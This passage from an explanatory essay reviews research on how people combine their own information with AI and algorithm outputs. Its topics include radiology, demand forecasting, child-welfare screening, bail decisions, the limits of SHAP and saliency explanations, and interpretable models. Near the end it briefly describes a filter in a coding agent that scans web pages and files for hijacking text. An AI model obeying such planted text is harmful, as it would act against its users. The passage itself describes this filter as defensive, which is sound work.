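This sort of mistake was common. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the prediction increased radiologists' average distance from the panel's answer by 0.042, compared with an average distance of 0.22. In another 25.1%, this assumption pointed in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence, and seeing the prediction reduced the distance by 0.095. In the rest, the assumption pointed in the right direction but could take the radiologist too far, and seeing the prediction increased the distance by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects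 almost cancel out.

The radiologists knew from the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray. They also had to pass a comprehension test and saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they began. Knowing the AI's inputs was evidently not enough to prevent double counting. As in the disease example, the radiologists would also have needed to know how closely the AI's evidence was related to their own.

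The equation is a simplification, and to estimate it the researchers had to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities captured everything in the X-ray that the radiologist and the AI had both used. Individuals also differed, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. But a model without double counting could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. A habit of caution, in which radiologists report whichever estimate is higher, could not explain it either, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

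Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read which cases. The best arrangement usually gave a case either to the AI alone, when it was confident, or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. If missing a disease was harmful enough, radiologists read about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. If the radiologists had been rational, the best arrangement would have had many more cases read by a person who also had the prediction.

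This advice might not apply to a hospital whose staff have used the same tool for years and learned how its mistakes relate to their own. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and a much more accurate model would leave fewer uncertain predictions for radiologists to misread.

### One weight for every case

People also misjudge when their own information matters. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which people take a weighted average of their own forecast and an algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

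Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 pairs of sunglasses and 100 packs of batteries next week. The manager knows that a festival will bring in 40 extra customers for sunglasses, so they forecast 140. They have no extra information about batteries but guess 120. The shop then sells 140 pairs of sunglasses and 100 packs of batteries. If the manager averages the two forecasts for each product, they get 120 and 110, which are wrong by 20 and 10. No single weighting removes both errors, because the manager would have to use only their own forecast for sunglasses and only the algorithm's for batteries.

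If people give an algorithm's advice the same weight every time, they follow it too closely when they have valuable information of their own and not closely enough when they don't. Participants in an online experiment showed this bias when they forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and it increased their prediction error by 20–61%.

Two further experiments tested remedies. In one, participants could see which features the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and their error fell by 25%. In the other, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%. The festival example shows why this should help. A manager who starts from 100 and adjusts only for information the algorithm lacks would add 40 to the sunglasses forecast and leave the batteries forecast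 unchanged.

An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, proposed that companies ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it didn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error. To give a complete forecast, the manager also has to estimate ordinary battery sales, which the algorithm already does better, and any error in that estimate goes into the result.

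The question works only if people know what the algorithm used. If the festival was already in the algorithm's calendar, the manager would count it twice by adding 40. People can check a list of the algorithm's inputs for a separate fact such as a festival. Such a list helps much less when a radiologist and an AI have interpreted the same image. This may be why participants in the demand experiment benefited from knowing the algorithm's inputs while the radiologists still double counted.

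### Photographs the AI did not have

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Patrick Hemmer and colleagues tested whether people can use information that a machine lacks, and made that information as clear as possible. Participants estimated house prices with help from an AI that worked from a table of facts about each house. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. They adjusted the AI's estimates well enough to do better than either a person or the AI alone.

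This result is an example of complementarity, in which a person and a machine together decide better than either does alone. In a later account, discussed in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two main sources. One is information asymmetry, as with the photograph. The other is capability asymmetry, where the person and the machine have the same information but are good at different things.

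A photograph is close to an ideal source of extra information. Most people can tell from one whether a house is well kept, and the machine's data, such as the number of bedrooms, contain little about its condition. The experiment shows that people can add valuable information to a machine's estimate under good conditions, but not how often they manage this when the extra information is vague, hard to interpret or already partly reflected in the machine's data.

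### Call workers in Allegheny County

Since 2016, workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a screening tool to help decide whether the county should investigate a reported concern about a child. The tool uses the county's administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Only the worker has the information from the phone call.

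For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some of its inputs incorrectly, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to test whether people notice when a machine is wrong. They compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

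The workers' other information helped mainly with errors of omission, according to the summary in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023). These are cases that the county would have failed to investigate if workers had relied on the score alone. Some of this benefit may come from ordinary caution, because a worker who investigates most of the worrying calls will investigate many that were scored too low without recognizing that any particular score is wrong.

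Anna Kawakami and colleagues then interviewed and observed workers at the same agency for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers used what they had heard on the phone and knew about families to decide how far to rely on the score, but they had to guess what had gone into it. Only some of them realized that the tool had no information from the call. They asked for a display that would better help them understand how their information differed from the tool's.

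These findings are compatible because a worker can notice that a score fits badly with everything else without knowing its inputs. Workers can look up a family's history themselves. If the records list several earlier investigations, the caller describes a serious injury and the score is 3, the worker has good reason to distrust the score. The fault affected information available to both the tool and the worker, so the worker could check it.

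A correct but surprising score is harder to deal with. Suppose the call sounds minor, the records the worker has read look harmless, and the score is 18. The score may reflect something in a record the worker hasn't opened, and then they should take it seriously. Or it may reflect an old report that the caller has just explained, and then the worker has information the tool lacks. To tell these cases apart, the worker has to know what information the tool used. De-Arteaga's study of faulty scores gives little evidence about how well workers do this.

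The study also couldn't determine how good the workers' decisions were overall, because the county learns what an investigation would find only if it carries one out. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### Reminding people what the model lacks

Telling workers what a tool leaves out is an obvious remedy if they otherwise have to guess. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 664 people in the United States, who predicted the sale prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a model's prediction. The researchers had withheld three of these facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. The model's accuracy was about 70%, compared with 81% for a version that had all eight facts.

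Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses but received no feedback on the other 12. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- One group received no message about the missing facts.
- A second group received a message at the start, naming the three facts the model didn't have.
- A third group received the same message and then a reminder with every house, which highlighted the three facts in yellow.

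The reminders changed how people made their predictions. Among those who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online, the third group's predictions followed a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing facts much more closely than the other groups' did. Without reminders, some experienced participants largely ignored the model, and one gave its missing information as a reason. With reminders, several said they started from the model's price and adjusted it for the bathrooms and materials, much like the method that worked in the demand experiment.

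But neither kind of message significantly improved accuracy. Participants beat the model by an average of about $17,500 with no message, $15,600 with the message at the start and $20,200 with constant reminders, differences that could easily be due to chance. Among less experienced participants, the message at the start made predictions slightly worse. This effect was only 0.035 standard deviations and barely reached statistical significance, so it may not replicate. If it is real, the general warning probably made novices trust the model less without helping them correct it.

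Holstein and colleagues suggest that the reminders had little effect because people could manage without them. Participants had only eight facts to consider and learned from the first 12 prices, and all three groups learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating. A call worker may have hundreds of facts available and seldom finds out soon afterwards whether a decision was right. Reminders might help more in that job, but this experiment doesn't show that they would, because they had no significant effect on accuracy.

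The three missing facts also differed in how much they could improve the model's predictions. Adding the materials rating raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but adding the type of heating raised it by less than 1. Heating is a good predictor of price by itself, but most of what it indicates was already available to the model from other facts, such as the year of construction. People who are told, correctly, that the model "doesn't know" the heating may therefore adjust for something the prediction already reflects. Participants in this study didn't make that mistake, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating and they learned that it made little difference.

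The experiment shows that people can improve on a model's predictions when researchers have withheld three of the most useful facts from the model. It can't show whether the participants did better than people without a model would have, because every participant saw the model's predictions.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges in many American courts receive a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They can override the accompanying recommendation, often because of something they have seen or heard in court. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined these overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using methods that account for the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges kept in jail.

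"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but the better judges seemed to use relevant private information more and to react less strongly to striking events.

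In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a recommendation removes an error if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge picks. Suppose an algorithm is right in about 85% of cases. A judge who overrides 100 of its recommendations at random will correct about 15 errors and create about 85. For overrides to help, the judge's private information has to identify a group of cases where the algorithm's error rate is more than three times its usual level.

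A defendant's manner in court is unlikely to be this informative in most cases. A violent charge may worry a judge, but if the risk score already includes the charge, a judge who overrides the score because of the charge counts it twice. The judge may not notice the mistake, since both the charge and the defendant's manner feel like things the algorithm didn't take into account.

Allegheny's call workers appear to have done better than most of these judges, but the two studies measured different things. De-Arteaga's team tested whether people depart from scores that a fault has made wrong, while Angelova's tested whether people can improve on an algorithm that is working normally, which is much harder. Holstein and colleagues cite findings that human discretion may reduce racial disparities in child-welfare screening but may worsen them in criminal justice.

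### What happens on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Combining the two led to losses in tasks where people made decisions, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something new.

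The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. This may be because people recognize good advice more easily on tasks they already do well. Models have become much better since these experiments, so the AI now outperforms people on more tasks. If the same pattern still holds, adding a person will lower performance more often.

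The average is weaker evidence about human-only information than it might seem. Rastogi and colleagues point out that many experiments gave people no reason to have an advantage. Some asked untrained online workers to do jobs that require expertise, and others gave the person and the model exactly the same information. If X_H contains nothing that X_M lacks, a person can help only by processing the same facts better. A pool of such experiments would probably show little complementarity, even if there is more of it in hospitals or at hotlines.

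The radiology experiment does not have this weakness, because its participants were experts, they had private information in two of the four conditions, and the history made their estimates more accurate. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' readings with the history would have reached an AUC of 0.88, better than the AI and most of the radiologists. The radiologists fell short of this because of how they combined the information.

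*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar problem in an experiment on fact-checking. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was, and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. However, showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

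In the two experiments, showing the AI's estimate to the person handling an uncertain case was harmful for radiologists and made almost no difference for fact-checkers. Fact-checkers may share less evidence with the AI than radiologists, who read the same X-ray it does, and so have less to count twice, but neither experiment tested this explanation. In both, most of the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case, so organizations may gain more from dividing the work well than from asking people to combine their opinion with the AI's on every case.

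### When human-only information helps

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of AI assistance as a balance between the new information the AI provides and the harm from combining it badly with what a person already knows. The same reasoning applies to what a person adds to a machine's output. The less the person's evidence overlaps with the machine's, the more there is to gain from combining them and the less evidence there is to count twice.

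Information that only the person has is therefore most likely to help when it is a definite fact with a known effect on the outcome and the machine's data don't already reflect it. The photographs in Hemmer's experiment are examples, as are a festival missing from the algorithm's calendar and the knowledge that a supposed naval facility is a school. People need little skill in probability to use such a fact, provided they know the machine didn't have it. Their information is more likely to do harm when it is an impression, when it comes from the same source as the machine's evidence, or when it mainly makes them more confident. Most of the judges' overrides and many of the radiologists' readings of uncertain cases probably fall into this second group.

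People also differ in how well they judge their own information. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. However, a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own skill more accurately. This fits the fact-checking result, where overconfidence was the main problem. The radiology findings also mean that a hospital can't safely assume its most senior doctors should be the ones to overrule the machine.

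A person deciding an individual case can't directly check whether their extra information is helping. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, and that current definitions don't specify how stable it should be when the cases or the people change. A court could identify which of its judges are among the 10% whose overrides improve decisions, but it would need years of their decisions and a way to estimate what the defendants they jailed would have done if released.

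## Explanations as a substitute for seeing the inputs

A doctor who wants to know whether a machine's estimate already reflects a symptom would ideally look at what the machine used. Often they can't, and many systems offer a post-hoc explanation instead, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. (Language models can also write accounts of their own answers, which have problems of their own.)

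### Feature attribution and saliency maps

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain models that work from a table of facts. It gives each input a number for how much that input raised or lowered the output. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

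Suppose a model estimates the chance of a disease from a patient's temperature and a blood test. Its average estimate is 20%, and for a patient with a fever and a positive test it gives 70%, so there are 50 points to divide. The software first works out what the model would estimate, on average, if it had only some of the facts:

- neither fact: 20%
- the fever only: 30%
- the positive test only: 40%
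- both: 70%

It then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order. If the fever comes first, it adds 10 points and the test adds 40. If the test comes first, it adds 20 points and the fever adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the fever 20 points and the test 30, which add up to 50.

For a model with m inputs, the value for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ g(S with i) − g(S) ]

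The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term g(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion sets, so software estimates the result from a sample.

These numbers don't show how much of the estimate depends on the two findings occurring together. In the example, the fever and the test together raise the estimate by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects of 10 and 20, and the formula splits the extra points equally. A second model that gave 40% for the fever alone and 50% for the test alone would have the same explanation. If the doctor found out that the thermometer was broken, the estimate should fall to 40% under the first model and 50% under the second,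 but the explanation wouldn't show which figure applied.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heatmap, which shades each part of the picture according to how much it influenced the output. The simplest version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. A radiologist might see the X-ray with a bright patch over the lower left lung.

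### When the explanation misreports the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black-box model can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. If a simple substitute matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

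A substitute can also match the outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to use them in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model could represent. Race may therefore have helped because it captured effects of age and criminal history that the simple model missed. Her objection concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores and doesn't settle whether they are fair.

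Feature attribution has a similar difficulty when inputs are correlated. Suppose a fever and a positive test always occur together, and the model uses only the test. To find g for the fever alone, the software might average over past patients who had a fever. All of them also had a positive test, so it gets 70% and gives the fever and the test 25 points each. If it instead fills in the missing test result at random from all patients, the fever correctly gets zero, but the software has to run the model on patients with a fever and a negative test, who don't exist. A doctor who sees only the numbers cannot tell which method the developers chose.

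Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, however the model uses them. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one explaining why the picture might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how misleading such maps can be by planting false clues in training data. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a model meant to judge bone age could read the tag instead. They compared models that relied on the tag with sound models that ignored it. They scored how closely each model's saliency maps matched an ideal map that shaded only the tag, on a scale from near 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones.

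On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The sound model's maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, although it wasn't using the tag. In a similar test on photographs of dogs, one standard method's maps matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A developer who looked at these maps could easily reject a sound model in the mistaken belief that it was using the tag.

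### When the explanation is right and the model is wrong

A faithful explanation describes the model's calculation, which may not reflect how the world works. For instance, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model from the 1990s would have listed asthma as a reason to expect a patient to survive. Such an explanation helps only if the reader recognizes that the reason is bad.

The explanation for a wrong answer often looks good. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive and may have produced the label, so the explanation makes the wrong answer more convincing.

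Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

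The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

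| Predictions shown | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the ordinary ones did good, and heatmaps did not significantly change that harm. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so their true effect could plausibly range from slight harm to recovering more than half the loss. A hospital has no good reason, based on this trial, to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard.

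Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the trial, describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmaps did contain a clue to this error, but a clinician had to notice the shading on the bones, realize that low bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. Someone who saw a bright patch over the chest might reasonably have assumed that the model had found something in the lung behind the ribs.

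Developers have more time than clinicians and can examine a model before anyone uses it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who didn't know that the classifier might be relying on a false clue, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people less willing to recommend the classifier, but not enough for them to reject it.

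Only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. These people knew about the possible clue and had a method that measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as a tag, affects the output. The method can only test a concept someone has already thought of, so it is better at confirming suspicions than raising them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective at detecting a false clue that nobody knew about. Both results could be right, since an explanation may contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice. Adebayo's team could compare a flawed model's maps with a sound model's, but a developer usually has no sound version for comparison.

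### Facts the model never had

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs, so a fact that was not an input gets no share, however important it is. In the example, the fever and the test account for the whole 50-point difference between the average estimate and this patient's. The shares always add up to the full difference, so the explanation looks complete even if the patient's grey face, which was not an input, should change the diagnosis.

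A display can make a missing fact look unimportant. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, the display put a dollar amount beside each of a house's six features, even for the model that used only four of them. For one house, that model's display listed −$11.5K for the year of construction, −$10.3K for the lack of a fireplace, and $0K for each of the two features the model didn't use. A zero can mean that the model used the feature but it made no difference to the price estimate for this house. It can also mean that the model had no information about the feature, in which case the buyer should consider it separately.

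This problem is more serious for judges who use COMPAS. According to Rudin, its prediction of re-arrest doesn't depend on how severe the current crime is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score already reflects a brutal assault will give the assault too little weight, and a list of the factors that raised the score won't correct the mistake unless the judge notices that the severity of the crime is missing from it.

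Counterfactual explanations have the same limit. They describe a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the output, such as "you would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt". If the applicant is about to start a much better job but the model has no information about it, the job can't appear in the explanation, and neither the applicant nor the bank can work out from the $1,000 how much the job should count.

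### Values the person cannot check

Even a faithful explanation of a sound model with all the relevant inputs can rest on a wrong number. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that typing errors in them have sometimes changed bail decisions. If 1% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

Suppose a clerk enters four previous arrests for a defendant who has had one. An explanation that attributes most of the defendant's high risk score to previous arrests describes the calculation correctly. The judge can catch the error if the display shows the number four and she has the court file, but not if the display only names the factor and gives the size of its effect. Similarly, if software had explained the recommendation to strike the school at Minab by citing the school's entry in the target database, the explanation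 would have been accurate even though the entry was wrong.

### When people can check the answer

Sometimes a person can check a machine's answer directly, without knowing how the machine reached it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes this at a large American hospital where radiologists used three AI tools that gave no reasons for their results. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months from January 2019 and recorded how 40 radiologists made over 1,000 diagnoses. In all three departments studied, the radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

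The lung cancer tool circled each spot on a CT scan that might be a nodule, a small growth. Radiologists didn't know why it had picked a spot, but they could examine the spot themselves. They changed the contrast, looked at older scans and scrolled through neighbouring slices, since a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops. In one case, the tool had marked three places that the radiologist had not. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. His colleagues regularly used the tool this way and valued it highly, even though it took extra time.

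The tool for breast cancer also marked places on an image, but radiologists dismissed most of the marks after a quick look. They saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They also found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and a mark on tissue they had already examined did not help them decide. The third tool estimated the age of a child's bones and put a number straight into the report, with no explanation for a radiologist to examine if they disagreed.

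Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the tools or accepted their results without much reflection. It's not clear that the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore theirs, because the hospital lacked full information about what later happened to patients.

These observations fit Fok and Weld's more general argument that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that its faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a way through. If it answers only "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws a path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. It doesn't matter whether the AI found the path by the method it describes or by luck.

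A person can benefit in this way even from a very poor model. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly and has help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person can always recognize the AI's correct answers, so they accept those and classify the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people with an AI and its explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and unaided people. In three others they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanation clearly seemed to help only in the remaining five, which are also the only tests where Fok and Weld judge that it let people check the answer. One of these is a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The others involved trivia, factual questions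 and multiple-choice tests, where an explanation might quote the passage that contains the answer.

This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, which makes a neat division easier to find. The kind of task may also matter more than the kind of explanation. Most of the failures involved predictions, such as whether someone would commit another crime, and no explanation lets people verify an event that hasn't happened. Fok and Weld largely accept this. They note that highlighted text works well for checking where Einstein was born but badly for judging whether a reviewer liked a film, and they think most real decisions are more like judging the review.

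The maze experiment is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, because a person who sees the path run through a wall has a reason to reject the answer. But while a valid path confirms the answer, an invalid one shows only that the AI's reason is wrong, since there may be another way through the maze.

Explanations can also expose a fault without verifying the answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and its heatmap highlights an object outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld acknowledge studies in which people benefited from seeing such glaring errors, but expect this to be rare, since models often make mistakes for credible reasons. The doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, and may wrongly reject a correct answer because the reason for it was bad.

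Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports their pessimism about ordinary explanations but suggests that the claim is slightly too strong. In the 2025 house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, ordinary SHAP values did not increase the helpfulness of the model that had more to add to people's own judgment. People's average error fell by 5.88 percentage points with SHAP values and by 5.96 without any explanation. Only highlighting the features that gave the model information people had missed increased the reduction, to 6.9 points. Nobody can verify a house's price from a highlighted row, so the highlighting apparently helped by directing people's attention. To produce it, the researchers first had to collect unaided guesses from other people, and a hospital would have to repeat this extra work for its own doctors.

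*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts rated counterfactual explanations as clearer and more trustworthy than two other kinds, but people can trust an explanation more without making better decisions.

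Some trials with positive results could not have detected overreliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, explanations made clinical decisions more accurate, but participants received only correct advice. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have done just as well. Researchers can look for this effect by making some explanations false. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors.

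Overreliance is also hard to count. Suppose a bank's model gives the same favourable prediction for two identical applicants, and only one repays. A loan officer who followed the model both times is counted as relying on it correctly once and overrelying on it once. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the officer followed the model when it was likely to do better than the officer would. By that standard, someone who accepts a wrong answer from a very accurate model may have made no mistake, and failing to prevent it should not count against an explanation.

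### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using interpretable models, which people can read directly, for decisions with high stakes. What counts as readable depends on the field, but for a table of facts it often means a model with very few rules. One way to build such a model is to have a computer search for the set of rules that minimizes:

(fraction of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

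λ is how much accuracy the developer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. This method produced a model with three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if they have more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS was about equally accurate on the same data.

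A judge can see that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and can check the defendant's age and record against the file. The rules are the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. The rules can still be wrong about the world, as the asthma rule was, but an expert has a fair chance of noticing.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved its predictions much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

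The Broward County result is weaker support than it looks, because whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no file contains. Even an ideal model would make many mistakes, and a simple one may come close to the best possible accuracy. The pneumonia studies suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and readability can be real but temporary, since readable models came close to the best methods only years later. Rudin herself says that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organizations don't have people who can do it.

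Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A judge can understand a rule about previous offences, but nobody could interpret a rule about the brightness of a single pixel, and no short list of rules could summarize an intelligence report. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks have greatly improved image recognition, but she suggests that models for such tasks could still be partly readable, for example by comparing a new case with similar past ones. A doctor can look at the past cases, but if a network has learned what counts as "similar", that part of the model remains a black box. One of the image studies on Fok and Weld's list tested both heatmaps and explanations based on typical examples. Neither enabled people using the AI to outperform both the AI alone and people working without it.

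Fok and Weld also doubt that readability improves individual decisions. They cite experiments that found no significant difference in people's performance between models that are readable by design and black boxes with post-hoc explanations. A person can read every weight in a large linear model and still not know whether its answer is right for this patient. This objection is fair if the aim is to catch a wrong answer in the next minute, but weaker for a developer with weeks to look for something like the asthma rule. Fok and Weld agree that explanations may be more useful for testing and auditing models. *Critical Engagement* (2025) defends readable medical models on different grounds, arguing that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can use it to question their own judgement and so get better at their work. This argument is philosophical, and trials would be needed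 to show whether doctors do improve.

Rudin proposes that governments ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model to interpret X-rays. A court using a readable model for the defendants in Broward County would have lost almost no accuracy.

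## What language models and agents reveal about the information they used

A language model can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, but these reasons come from the same model as the answer and may leave out whatever information influenced it most. Users have trouble checking the reasons because the model was usually given far more text than they have seen.

### What the model has in front of it

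A language model draws on its training and on its context, the text and images that the software gives it for a particular request. The user's own message may be a small part of the context. The rest can include:

- system instructions, which the company running the service writes, and which might tell the model to recommend the company's own products
- retrieved documents, the passages that search software picked out as relevant
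- stored memory, notes that the software kept from earlier conversations
- tool results, the text that comes back when the model opens a web page, queries a database or runs a program
- messages from other agents, if several share a job.

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. The software that runs the agent can add text to the model's context while it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a filter in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that scans web pages and files for text meant to hijack the model. If the filter finds any, it adds a warning to the model's context.

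Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why some card payments failed last night and to fix the problem. Products differ in what they display, but the job might go like this:

| Step | What the model has | What reaches the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The request arrives | The request, the system instructions, and a note from March naming the shop's payment provider | The request |
| 2. The model makes a plan | Its full reasoning, including a second possible cause | A four-line plan |
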